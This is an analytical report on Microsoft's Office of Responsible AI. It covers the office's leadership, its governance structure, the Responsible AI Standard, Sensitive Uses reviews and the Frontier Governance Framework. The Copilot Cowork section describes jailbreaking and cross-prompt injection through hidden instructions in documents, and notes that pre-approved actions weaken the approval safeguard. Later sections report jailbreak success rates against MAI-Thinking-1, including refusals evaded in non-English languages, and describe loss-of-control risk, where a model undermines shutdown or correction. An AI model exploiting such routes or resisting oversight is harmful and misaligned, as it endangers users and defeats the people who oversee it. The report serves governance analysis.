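# Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI: Natasha Crampton and the company's AI governance

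## What the office is, how it began and who it answers to

Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes the company's internal rules for artificial intelligence and reviews the uses most likely to harm people. Microsoft created it in 2019. Natasha Crampton, a technology lawyer, has led it from the start as the company's first Chief Responsible AI Officer.

A Microsoft training unit for other organisations, online by 2024, lists four jobs for the office: setting company-wide rules and defining which teams carry which duties, helping employees and customers prepare to follow the rules, reviewing sensitive cases, and helping to shape new laws, norms and standards outside Microsoft. So the office that writes Microsoft's own AI rules also helps to argue the company's case when governments write theirs. Within the office, Mike Jackson heads AI governance, enablement and legal work, according to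 Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated post about the company's IT department. Amanda Craig Deckard, who used to run the company's cybersecurity policy team, leads the global public policy team, according to her Microsoft staff profile, *Amanda Craig Deckard*.

Nearly everything outsiders know about the office comes from Microsoft itself. The main source is an annual Transparency Report, which the company first published in May 2024. The third edition, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), appeared in September and covers the governance structure, the rules and the number of reviews. Microsoft chooses what to count and what to leave out, so the reports are good evidence of how the company intends the system to work but weaker evidence of how it works under pressure. Outside studies are scarce. The best known is a joint case study by Santa Clara University's Markkula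 Center for Applied Ethics and the World Economic Forum, summarised in the Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021). It is more than five years old, and it wasn't a neutral test because the Forum was looking for organisations that had already made progress.

### From a committee to an office

Aether, a committee whose name stands for AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research, preceded the office. It brought together experts in AI, ethics, law and policy from across Microsoft to recommend how the company should develop and sell AI. Eric Horvitz, a senior scientist at Microsoft Research, founded it with Brad Smith, the company's president, and became its chair. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, gives the founding date as 2016, while Microsoft dates the launch to 2017. Horvitz's page also calls 2017 the committee's first year, so the dates probably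 differ only because of what is counted as the beginning.

In that first year an Aether working group proposed criteria for picking out "sensitive" AI projects, the ones that needed special review before release. Microsoft still uses them in much the same form. Aether also helped to draft the six principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018 and has kept ever since:

- **Fairness:** AI systems should treat people equitably, including when they allocate opportunities or resources.
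- **Reliability and safety:** they should work well across different conditions, even ones their designers did not intend.
- **Privacy and security:** they should protect people's data by design.
- **Inclusiveness:** they should serve people of all backgrounds and abilities.
- **Transparency:** people should correctly understand what a system can do.
- **Accountability:** people should answer for AI systems and stay in control of them.

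These are general enough that few people would object to any of them, but that also makes them harder to apply. An engineer cannot tell from the word "accountability" what to build or test.

Aether's other limit was that it could only advise. The sensitive-uses group took hard or novel cases to the full committee, which took questions that remained open to Microsoft's Senior Leadership Team, often with several options and their trade-offs. Still, according to Horvitz's page, the reviews led Microsoft to decline some customer engagements and limit others. One of the refusals, over live facial recognition for a California police department, was based on a limit the company had set as early as 2018, before the office existed. The committee could deal with the cases that reached it, but Microsoft still had no rulebook setting out what the principles required of every engineering team.

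In a post for Microsoft (2021), Crampton wrote that principles for AI had multiplied across the industry and people largely agreed on them, but that having principles "alone is not enough"; the hard work was turning them into practices. World Economic Forum researchers called this general problem the "intention-action gap", and the gap was wide at Microsoft, which then had more than 145,000 employees. The company had faced the same problem with privacy, security and accessibility, and it copied the arrangement that had worked there, which it calls hub and spoke. A small centre sets a common standard, and people inside each product group apply it.

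Horvitz's page says the office took over the Sensitive Uses review that Aether had been running. Neither Crampton nor Horvitz cites a particular failure as the reason for the change. In autumn 2019 Microsoft issued the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules that teams must follow. Aether's experts helped write the Standard and continued to advise.

In 2021 the hub had a third member, a group called Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering, or RAISE, which built the software and systems that let engineers follow the rules. Crampton's description of the division of labour was clear. Aether supplied expertise, the office set policy and RAISE built the tools. (An ethics and society team, separate from all three, helped designers apply the principles until Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023.)

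### Natasha Crampton

Crampton worked at law firms in Australia and New Zealand, specialising in copyright, privacy and internet safety, according to her biography for the UN Global Compact, the United Nations' corporate responsibility initiative. She then spent seven years at Microsoft's subsidiaries there, helping customers in heavily regulated industries move their computing to the cloud. She next became lead counsel to Aether, so she knew the committee's methods and limits before she set up the office that took over much of its work. ChIPs, a network for women in technology, law and policy, says she has held her present title since 2019.

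She has also sat, in a personal capacity, on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which worked on recommendations for governing AI internationally. This overlaps with her work for Microsoft. In *Seven things to know about Responsible AI*, a Microsoft interview from early 2023, Crampton said one of her jobs was to track AI regulation everywhere and help the company develop positions on it.

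Some of those positions favour new law. In her 2021 post, Crampton wrote that the facial recognition case had helped to persuade Microsoft that the technology needed both public debate and legislation. On most other questions, she has emphasised making rules fit together across borders. For example, in *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the announcement of that year's report, Hutson and Crampton (2025) wrote that governments were still working out what efficient and effective regulation looks like, and tied the answer to the adoption of AI across borders. They also accepted that responsibility should extend along the whole supply chain, from model developers to application builders to users, but warned that it is hard to settle what each owes the others.

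In September 2024, Crampton and Smith published a joint post on international institutions, Microsoft's *Global governance* (2024). They reported that many of the people they had consulted wanted a mixture of old and new bodies, including a network of AI safety institutes, a series of summits and a report on the state of the science. They saw a particular role for the UN in building a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and in finding consensus. Their views drew on a Microsoft study of how other fields are governed internationally. The company had invited experts to its Redmond campus for a day and then published their chapters as a book. The institutions they discussed included the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and the Financial Stability Board.

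Her most recent theme is "AI sovereignty", the wish of governments to control the AI their countries depend on. Crampton told Pascale Davies in Geneva, around the time of the UN's AI for Good summit, that sovereignty "doesn't mean doing it alone" (Euronews, *‘AI sovereignty doesn’t mean doing it alone,’ says Microsoft's AI responsibility chief*, 2026). According to Allen's summary in *Microsoft’s AI Sovereignty Model Could Shape the Future of Government AI* (2026), she argues that countries should use the best technology in the world, adapt it to their own laws, languages and values, and keep control of how it is deployed. She also warned that the digital divide between rich and poor countries could become a larger AI divide. Allen, a trade journalist, called the sovereignty argument a clever position for Microsoft, since it lets the company tell governments that they can buy its products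 and remain sovereign. That seems right. It doesn't make the argument wrong, but a reader should weigh Crampton's views knowing that she speaks as an officer of a company that sells cloud services to governments.

### Who can decide

By 2026 Microsoft had built several layers of governance around the office. The 2026 report describes most of them, but the information on the roles of the Senior Leadership Team and Aether comes from the older training unit.

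| Body | People | Part in AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Senior Leadership Team | Microsoft's top executives | Decides the most sensitive, novel and significant AI matters; sets the AI principles |
| Responsible AI Council | Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, with corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business | Oversees the programme at quarterly meetings |
| Office of Responsible AI | Natasha Crampton and her staff | Writes the rules, reviews high-impact uses, works on public policy |
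| Division leads and champions | Employees inside the divisions and product groups | Put the rules into practice and advise colleagues |
| Product and engineering teams | Developers across the company | Build the AI systems and must follow the rules |
| Aether | Researchers and other experts under Eric Horvitz | Advises senior leadership and the office |
| Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Members of the board of directors | Hears regularly from the responsible AI leaders |

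The office has the most authority over rules. It wrote the Standard and runs the review of high-impact uses. Its authority over individual products is less clear. Microsoft describes the office's role in those reviews as oversight and guidance, and according to the training unit, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the hardest cases. In its post, the IT department compares the office to a compass and says the Council "has its hands on the steering wheel".

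The executives who supervise the safeguards also run the business. Scott is chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. The vice presidents on the Council come from engineering, sales and the business functions, and each has a division lead who turns policy changes into daily practice. A good argument for this design is that a vice president who has attended the quarterly meeting can order a division to comply, which Crampton, on the organisation chart, cannot do. An equally plain objection is that these executives also have products to ship and targets to meet. An outsider cannot tell from the structure alone whether safeguards or commercial goals take priority when they conflict.

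At lower levels, the system depends on champions, who are nominated by their leadership teams and do the work on top of a full-time job. They explain the rules, spot problems and pass sensitive cases up. In the training unit, Microsoft stresses that they inform decision-makers "instead of policing". Champions in the IT department have a somewhat stronger role, since they also review the impact assessments in which teams describe whom a new system might affect and how. Even so, a champion who objects to a launch is usually objecting to a colleague's project, and sometimes to a manager's.

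Microsoft has given two different descriptions of the office's link to the board. In its IT post, Microsoft wrote that the office reports "into the Microsoft Board of Directors". The 2026 report makes a weaker claim, that the company's responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, so that directors can see progress and consider AI in wider discussions of strategy and risk. A reporting line would let directors instruct the office and protect it from management, which a briefing does not. The 2026 description is safer to rely on because it comes from the formal account of the programme and names the committee.

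Crampton's immediate superior is harder to identify. One candidate is the head of Microsoft's Trusted Technology Group, whose corporate vice president in 2025 was Teresa Hutson. Hutson and Crampton both signed the foreword to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), where Hutson's name comes first, and the announcement of the report. They could have signed as superior and subordinate or as colleagues with neighbouring responsibilities. In 2026 Crampton signed the foreword alone. The index of posts on Microsoft's *Responsible AI* blog lists Jenny Lay-Flurrie as vice president of the Trusted Technology Group in October 2026. It still lists Crampton under her old title that September, with no group beside it. If the office does belong to the group, another executive stands between Crampton and Smith, probably with a say over her budget and staff. The 2026 description of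 the programme's governance does not mention the group.

It also doesn't mention Aether, which is odd because that committee produced both the principles and the first reviews. Horvitz's undated page describes Aether as still active but with a narrower job, advising senior leadership, the office and engineers on new problems. The committee organises "Laser studies", in which experts from several teams spend weeks or months on one emerging technology and report to the company's leaders. Two of these studies examined GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, and OpenAI's GPT-4, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release. But the page describes nothing clearly more recent than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

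Since then the office has taken on similar work. In 2025 it launched an Emerging Technologies programme to examine new capabilities, such as AI systems that remember their users or operate a computer, before formal policy covers them. Aether may still give advice outside the formal chain of command, which would explain why a description of that chain leaves it out. The office may also have taken over part of the committee's last remaining role, as it took over the reviews in 2019.

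## How Microsoft writes its AI rules and reviews high-impact uses

The Responsible AI Standard is the office's main set of rules. Microsoft has issued three versions, in 2019, 2022 and 2026, and added separate rules for generative AI in between. Because written rules can't cover every use of AI, the office also reviews the riskiest uses case by case in its Sensitive Uses programme.

### The 2022 Standard

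Microsoft first made the Standard public in June 2022, when it released the second version. More than 30 scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote it, according to a Microsoft reference guide, and Fortune (2022) reported that it was 27 pages long. Microsoft explained in the introduction that laws had not caught up with the risks of AI.

The Standard breaks each principle into goals, which are outcomes that a team must secure. In the post announcing the Standard, Microsoft (2022) gave the example of accountability, whose goals cover impact assessments, data governance and human oversight. Each goal has requirements, which are the steps the team must take, and the Standard points to tools that help with them.

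One goal is to fix predictable or known failures of an AI system as quickly as possible. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy paper from May 2023, sets out the steps. The team looks for possible harms by red teaming, which means attacking its own system to see how it fails, and repeats this as the system develops. It then measures how common those harms are, and tests and installs safeguards against them. Engineers can act on these steps, but the goal as Microsoft describes it sets no deadline for repairs and no level of harm that would block a release, so a lot still depends on the judgement of whoever applies it.

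Some requirements came from failures that outsiders found. An academic study showed that speech-to-text technology made nearly twice as many errors for some Black and African American speakers as for white speakers. In response, Microsoft consulted a sociolinguist and collected more varied speech data. It then set out in the Standard the steps teams must take to give different demographic groups a similar quality of service.

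Much of the later process depends on the impact assessment, a document for which Microsoft (2022) published a template. In it, a team writes down what its system is for, whom it will affect besides the paying customer, how it might harm or benefit each of those groups, and how it plans to address the harms. The team also considers "unsupported uses". Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to an international questionnaire, defines these as foreseeable uses that the team did not design or evaluate the system for, or that customers should avoid.

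### Generative AI and the 2026 rewrite

In 2023 Microsoft wrote further requirements for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound. The requirements follow the four functions in a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology: govern, map, measure and manage. According to Microsoft's 2024 report, a team that built on a ready-made model had to study the available information about the model's limits, identify the risks, and measure the risks and the safeguards. It also needed a way to roll the product back if something went wrong. For high-risk applications, experts from outside the product team did the red teaming.

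For products that outrun the formal rules, the office's Emerging Technologies programme issues early guidance, which it bases on the Sensitive Uses cases it sees and on talks with researchers and product planners. The same team had already drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and AI agents during 2024, so the programme's launch the next year probably gave a name to work that Microsoft was already doing. (An agent is a system that carries out a task of several steps with some independence.)

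Microsoft can issue guidance of this kind quickly, but it accumulates. By 2025 a team could be subject to the 2022 Standard, the generative AI requirements, several sets of guidance and, for the most advanced models, the Frontier Governance Framework. The 2026 rewrite was partly an attempt to organise these rules. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, and Microsoft says it analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws.

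The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers. It has separate requirements for three layers of technology:

- **Models**, such as MAI-Image-2, which turns written descriptions into pictures.
- **Platform services**, such as Foundry Agent Service, which customers use to build their own agents.
- **Applications**, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in the company's office software.

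Each layer has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether any of its capabilities or uses call for extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a product is agentic or uses a frontier model. An assistant that can send emails by itself would have to meet the core requirements for applications and the scenario requirements for agents. This design lets the office change one scenario when a new risk appears, without rewriting everything else.

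The Deployer Chapter is entirely new. It applies when Microsoft gives employees another company's AI application or puts one on its own websites and products. The team must read the developer's documentation, assess the risks of its own intended use, and record any remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead. It must also plan for incidents and make sure someone can override or halt the system. The written reasons may be the most useful part, because a later investigator can compare them with what happened.

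One set of scenario requirements, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations, remember their users and adapt to them over time. Microsoft requires teams to use techniques that prevent the system from behaving as if it were human, and to set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement. Young people get stronger protection. The policy is in tension with a commercial aim, because Microsoft is adding memory and personalisation to its assistants, and these features make a chatbot easy to grow attached to. How well the policy works will depend on where teams must set those boundaries, which the company has not specified in its report.

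Anyone can read the 2022 Standard, its impact assessment template and the accompanying guide. For the 2026 version, Microsoft describes the structure and gives examples but does not reproduce the requirements. Outsiders cannot tell from the report whether the company has kept, tightened, relaxed or dropped the 2022 goal about repairing failures. Microsoft also plans to update the requirements regularly, which will make it harder to know which rules applied to a product at release.

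### Restricted uses and routine release reviews

The office rules on some uses in advance instead of case by case. It calls these Restricted Uses and updates the list periodically. In 2025 Microsoft defined them as uses subject to specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment. The Deployer Chapter states more bluntly that a deployment in a restricted category cannot proceed.

The European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, including social scoring. To prepare for the bans, which took effect in February 2025, Microsoft added matching Restricted Uses and sent its engineering teams a questionnaire about systems already on the market. Experts read the answers and followed up where something was unclear. The questions remain in the company's workflow software, so teams building new systems answer them too. Microsoft also changed its contracts to forbid customers from using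 its AI services for social scoring.

Generative AI products and features go through a separate review before release. Between July 2025 and June 2026, teams submitted nearly 2,500 of them, compared with just over 1,300 in 2024. To cope with the volume, Microsoft has automated the first step. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software assigns it requirements based on its risk. This spares simple products unnecessary requirements, but a wrong answer can leave a risky product with too few. Microsoft says it added quality controls at the same time, but it doesn't report how many errors they catch.

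### How a Sensitive Uses review works

A Sensitive Uses review is slower and more individual. Employees must report an AI system to the office if its foreseeable use or misuse could do any of the following:

- affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, as a system that sets priorities for access to healthcare might;
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, for example through a faulty safety alert in a factory;
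- restrict human rights, for example where cameras with image recognition in public places could limit freedom of assembly.

Because the criteria cover misuse, a product team can't avoid review by saying it never intended the harmful use. According to Microsoft's training unit *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, the duty also applies to staff who deal with customers, who use the same criteria to spot cases that need more scrutiny before going ahead.

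The Sensitive Uses review of Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts respond to cyberattacks, for example, began when the product team noticed during its impact assessment that the tool might meet the criteria. The product team's responsible AI champion helped it submit the case early in development, and the Sensitive Uses team confirmed that the criteria applied. One risk was that analysts would come across offensive material or malicious code. According to Microsoft, filtering it all out would have made the tool useless to them, so the team let analysts see such content when they asked for it.

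Reviewers work from the impact assessment, the product documentation and repeated conversations with the team, and call in specialists as needed. They take unusually novel or high-impact cases to a Sensitive Uses Panel, whose members come from engineering, research, human rights, policy, legal and customer-facing work. After the review, the Sensitive Uses team issues requirements specific to that project, in addition to those in the Standard.

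The best published example of such requirements comes from Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiologist's report. The main danger was a draft that did not match the radiologist's findings. To meet the reviewers' requirements, Microsoft left the feature off by default and prevented drafts from being filed in a patient's record until the radiologist had reviewed and signed them. More than 100 radiologists then tried it on 40,000 reports in a private preview. By the end of the public preview that followed, radiologists were accepting half the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with minor edits or none. That is good evidence that they found the drafts useful, but weaker evidence that the drafts were accurate, because a hurried radiologist who trusted the tool too much would also accept inaccurate ones.

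The process depends on someone reporting the case. The champions and the routine release review should catch some products that a team failed to report, since both check for high-impact uses. Microsoft has not said how often they catch one.

### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is an agent inside Microsoft 365 that carries out office tasks from plain-language requests, such as emailing an attachment or arranging a meeting. Microsoft says it qualified for a Sensitive Uses review "because of Cowork's agentic capabilities". This is a little surprising, because none of the three criteria mentions agents and a calendar assistant does not obviously threaten anyone's rights or safety. The reviewers may have reasoned that a mistaken email can lead to someone losing their job, or they may now treat powerful agents as sensitive by default. Either approach is sensible, but it means the published criteria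 no longer reliably show which products get reviewed.

The reviewers worked with the company's AI Red Team to identify several risks. Users might trick Cowork into ignoring its safety rules ("jailbreaking"). An outsider might plant hidden instructions in a document or web page that Cowork reads (cross-prompt injection). Cowork might also produce harmful content or get things wrong. The product team built its own tests for these problems and found what Microsoft calls "a higher degree of resistance". The company gives no scores and does not say what it compared the results with.

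The main safeguard is an approval step. Before Cowork sends or changes anything, the user must explicitly agree, unless they already gave permission in the original instructions. Someone who asks Cowork to summarise a set of notes and email them to a colleague may have already given permission, and so may not see the message before it goes. The exception is understandable, since confirming every action twice would be tiresome, but it weakens the defence against hidden instructions, which could alter the content of an email that the user has approved in advance.

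Other safeguards limit the damage Cowork can do. It has only the access that its user already has, flags suspected injection attempts, and refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance or profile people by protected characteristics. Microsoft does not say which of these safeguards the reviewers demanded and which the product team would have built anyway, so it is unclear how much the review changed the product.

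Microsoft first offered its Cowork agent through the Frontier programme in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June. The company says the interval allowed the team to collect feedback and check that the safeguards worked in real use. It does not report what users found or whether the team changed anything as a result.

### Uses that Microsoft declined or limited

Microsoft has named very few uses that it turned down outright. The clearest example is a contract with a California police department that wanted to run real-time facial recognition on officers' body and dashboard cameras on patrol. Microsoft confirmed in *Governing AI* that it refused the deal after a Sensitive Uses review found the use premature. Facial recognition is technically harder in uncontrolled settings like streets.

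A product team could reduce the risks that reviewers found in Cowork by changing the product. In the police case, part of the objection was to the lack of any law, which a product change such as an approval button could not fix. Microsoft did turn down business in that case, but the limit it applied is older than the office, so the case is poor evidence of how willing the office itself is to refuse a sale.

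Microsoft limits uses more often than it refuses them, or at least it talks about the limits more. Custom Neural Voice, which creates a synthetic voice almost identical to a real person's, went through several Sensitive Uses reviews. It can help people who are about to lose their voice to an illness, but it can also help fraudsters. Microsoft kept the product but restricted who could buy it, required the speaker's consent, and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was actively taking part. Customers may not use it to impersonate political figures in ways that could mislead the public.

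These reviews led to a wider policy called Limited Access. Customers who want a covered service must apply, state their intended use and show that it is on Microsoft's approved list. In June 2022 the company extended the policy to facial recognition. As Fortune noted, businesses such as Uber were using the technology to check that drivers matched their accounts, a much narrower task than scanning passers-by on a street.

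SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that Microsoft would retire Azure cloud services that inferred emotional states, or attributes such as gender and age, from people's faces. Crampton reasoned that an AI system has to be an appropriate solution to the problem it is meant to solve. The decision may be a better sign of the Standard's influence than the police case, since Microsoft was withdrawing features it already sold.

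### What the case numbers can show

Since 2019 the Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions. Over 450 of them, nearly a quarter, came in the year to June 2026. Microsoft gives percentages for some groups within that year, which can be used to estimate the number of cases.

| Submissions, July 2025 to June 2026 | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All Sensitive Uses submissions | 100% | 450 |
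| Agents, computer use or autonomy in office work | More than 30% of all | More than 135 |
| Custom solutions for customers | Nearly 30% of all | 135 |
| Custom solutions in healthcare and life sciences | Nearly 21% of custom solutions | 28 |
| Custom solutions in financial services | 10% of custom solutions | 14 |

The healthcare figure of 28 covers only custom work. It leaves out Microsoft's own health products, such as Copilot Health, a service for personal health questions that also went through review, so the total number of health cases must be higher. The groups can also overlap, since a custom solution may well be an agent.

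The programme received about 50% more submissions in the latest year than the 300 Microsoft counted in 2023. Routine reviews of generative AI grew faster, nearly doubling between 2024 and the year to June 2026. This could be because most new AI features raise no special concern, or because teams report a smaller share of the sensitive ones than they used to, and the published figures are consistent with both explanations.

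The three Transparency Reports describe the programme but don't give the number of cases that the reviewers refused or the number in which they changed the product. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. The count of submissions would be 450 whether the reviewers approved every case without asking for anything or rejected half. A rising count could mean that staff have become better at spotting risks, or only that Microsoft is building more risky products.

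A refusal rate would help, but it would also need careful interpretation. A low rate might mean that reviewers are timid. It might equally mean that teams know the rules and drop their worst ideas before submitting them, or that early advice fixes most problems. To distinguish these explanations, an outsider would want to know how often reviewers imposed conditions, whether teams met them before release, how often executives overruled reviewers, and how many products were later found to have needed a review they never had. Microsoft probably has some of this information, because in September 2024 it introduced an internal dashboard that tracks whether teams across the company have completed their responsible AI requirements.

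## How Microsoft assesses and clears its most advanced models

In a Sensitive Uses review, Microsoft looks at how people might use or misuse a product. A separate procedure, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers its most advanced models and deals with dangers from what a model can do, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The company published the framework in February 2025 and revised it a year later.

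### The commitments behind the framework

Microsoft's commitments on these models began as voluntary pledges and have gradually become tied to law:

- In July 2023, as part of a round of pledges at the White House, Microsoft (2023) promised that independent outside experts would red-team any new and highly capable foundation model it trained, before release. (A foundation model is a general model that developers build many products on.) The tests would include dangerous capabilities.
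- In May 2024 Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which governments supported. The framework grew out of these.
- In February 2025 the company published the first version.
- Later that year the EU finalised a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Microsoft says it was among the first companies to release a model under the code. The model was MAI-Image-1, an image generator, and the company published a model card and a summary of the training data.
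- In February 2026 Microsoft published the second version, which refers to the EU AI Act and to new laws in California and New York.

### How a model gets cleared

The procedure begins with a leading indicator assessment, which screens models using general benchmarks. Under the 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff test general reasoning, science and mathematics, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. Microsoft treats these abilities as precursors of the dangerous ones. It uses only benchmarks on which the best models typically still score below 70%, because a new model could hardly stand out on an easier test. Staff run the screening during and after the main phase of training, after the later training that shapes the model's behaviour, and before deployment, then repeat it at least every six months.

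A model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to a deeper capability assessment. Testers try hard to bring out the dangerous capability itself, since weak testing could make a dangerous model look safe. They may fine-tune the model for the task, connect it to tools or run several copies together. Microsoft expects them to match the resources a realistic attacker would have.

The assessors may also consider how much the model adds to what people can do with existing tools, including models that anyone can download. This is reasonable, because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is available to anyone. But if every developer reasons this way, each release makes the next one look safer, and a model can get a lower risk rating even as the overall danger rises.

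Microsoft then scores the model as low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability. These are the thresholds for advanced autonomy:

| Level | What the model can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software work that would take a person less than an hour | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary AI rules |
| Medium | Harder tasks on its own, including software work worth a few hours of human labour, but it needs people's help with complex errors or changes in its operating environment | Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary AI rules |
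| High | Either a range of generalist tasks worth several days of human labour, including recovery from complex errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and mitigations |
| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, at a fraction of the human labour cost and with a major acceleration of the research | Further review and mitigations |

The levels do not clearly cover a model that can reliably do a full day's software work without help. That is more than the description of medium covers but less than several days' work, so the assessors would have to decide where the model belonged.

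A high score brings stricter security, which should keep out most cybercrime groups and malicious insiders. Microsoft encrypts the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), limits access to them and has specialists simulate a theft. It expects a critical score to require measures such as tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the network, but concedes that these practices need more work. The safety measures include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring its use for abuse and releasing the model to trusted users first.

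Staff then test the model again, and it must score low or medium. If Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it has promised to pause development and deployment.

This works better for weapons than for autonomy. A model can refuse to discuss nerve agents and still be useful, but customers would be paying for an agent's ability to do several days of work unaided. On a strict reading, Microsoft could not release an in-house agent that good unless it found some way to restrain it. The assessors may count safeguards outside the model, which could avoid this problem, but Microsoft does not explain how those safeguards would lower an autonomy score.

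### Who decides, and what the office does

The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", make the final decision. They receive the test results and a recommendation, which must state that safeguards have brought the model down to low or medium risk, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it in a secure and trustworthy way. The officers must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to find out what the model could do. The 2026 wording on all of this is unchanged from Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025).

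Microsoft does not name the officers. They probably include Brad Smith and Kevin Scott, who lead the Responsible AI Council, and Crampton could be a delegate. The only power the framework gives her by title is to review changes to Microsoft's practices before the company adopts them, and its wording, "reviewed", does not require her approval.

The office has more influence through its own rules. According to Microsoft, the frontier-model requirements in the new Responsible AI Standard lead teams to the same expectations as the framework. The office therefore helps decide what a team must do before the recommendation is submitted, but formally it has no veto over the release. In 2026 Microsoft added that experts independent of the model's developers decide whether to bring in outside testers. Some of these experts may work for Crampton, but they could equally come from the AI Red Team.

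### What changed in 2026

Microsoft says in its 2026 Transparency Report that the changes to the framework "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". The two versions differ in several places that look like policy:

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | The same, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
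| Models that need the first screening | Any that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them; any whose pre-training took more than 10²⁶ operations | Any that fall under frontier-model laws; any that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes |
| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | A significant jump past the existing frontier in one general ability, or better than the frontier in most of them | No definition |
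| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to the deployed model's risk profile |
| Outside testers | "As appropriate" | In ways that suit the model's risk, with disclosure "where applicable" |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | Alongside adoption, where appropriate | Within 30 days for material revisions |

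Some of the edits make the framework stricter. They rightly add two risks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means that a model undermines people's ability to direct, modify or shut it down, and harmful manipulation means that it distorts beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. But Microsoft has set no thresholds for these risks and says it is still researching how to test for them, so assessors cannot yet score a model meaningfully on either.

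Microsoft has loosened its rules for the deeper assessments. The 2025 version required the company to repeat them on a fixed schedule, but now someone must first decide that a change to the model is material. Even an unchanged model can become more dangerous as outsiders find better ways to prompt it or better tools to connect it to. The six-monthly screening remains and may catch some of this, but it measures general ability rather than specific risks such as help with a pathogen.

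The new rule on which models to screen is harder to judge. It brings in some smaller models, because the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Microsoft's old trigger. But Microsoft also dropped the trigger based on a model's expected capabilities, which could catch a model that was unusually capable for its size. The company has now tied its screening to laws that rely heavily on computing thresholds, although in 2025 it called the link between computing and performance imperfect.

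Microsoft's statement may still be true of its practice. For instance, if none of its own models had ever needed a deeper assessment, dropping the six-monthly repeats would have changed nothing in practice. But outsiders can only hold the company to its written commitments, and Microsoft did change those. The statement also fits poorly with another passage in the same Transparency Report, where Microsoft presents the addition of loss of control as one of the year's improvements.

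### MAI-Thinking-1

The most informative public case is MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model. Microsoft AI, the unit that builds the company's own models, trained it from scratch and described it in a June 2026 technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*. Selected customers tried the model in a private preview before the public preview began in August.

The unit's red teamers ran more than 2,170 scenarios in fifteen rounds, each scenario lasting five to ten turns of conversation. Their attacks succeeded roughly 22% less often against the final candidate than against the versions before mitigation, though the unit doesn't give the starting rate. The unit also tried about 9,500 jailbreak prompts. The simplest kind succeeded 4.4% of the time and the most adaptive kind 26.8%, close to the rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside vendors tested the model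 separately. These or other testers got the model to respond in Yoruba, Khmer and four other languages with content that it reliably refused to produce in English, and the unit added training data to close much of that gap.

However, structured tests for dangerous capabilities were "out of scope for this release". The unit did check whether the model refused requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and reports a better balance of safety and helpfulness than Sonnet 4.6 on that subject. But refusal tests don't measure how much help the model could give to someone who got past the refusals. A capability test would have been useful for that, since more than a quarter of adaptive jailbreaks across all subjects succeeded.

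Whether Microsoft broke its own rules depends partly on the model's size. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 34.7 billion parameters at a time, and the unit trained its base model on 33.55 trillion tokens:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations

That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about one fourteenth of Microsoft's old trigger. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns from feedback on its attempts. That stage would have had to add another 3 × 10²⁴ operations to pass the EU threshold, which is possible but would be a lot for a model of this size.

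The old capability trigger probably wouldn't have applied to the model either, because the 2025 definition covered only models that went beyond the frontier. Microsoft AI writes that the model "does not lead the field", and it scored 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a hard set of software problems, against 58.6% for the best model in the comparison. Requiring a model to go beyond the frontier is a weakness of the framework for any company that is catching up, because its model can be nearly as capable as the leading ones, and nearly as dangerous, without qualifying for the deeper tests.

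So Microsoft seems to have followed the framework as written. It is less clear that it kept its 2023 pledge to get outside testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing any "new and highly capable" model of its own. Microsoft could reply that a mid-sized model isn't highly capable, but that is hard to reconcile with the technical report, in which the unit calls the model powerful and compares it with other companies' leading models. It could also reply that the red teaming for cyber misuse was enough, but cyber testing doesn't cover biological and chemical weapons.

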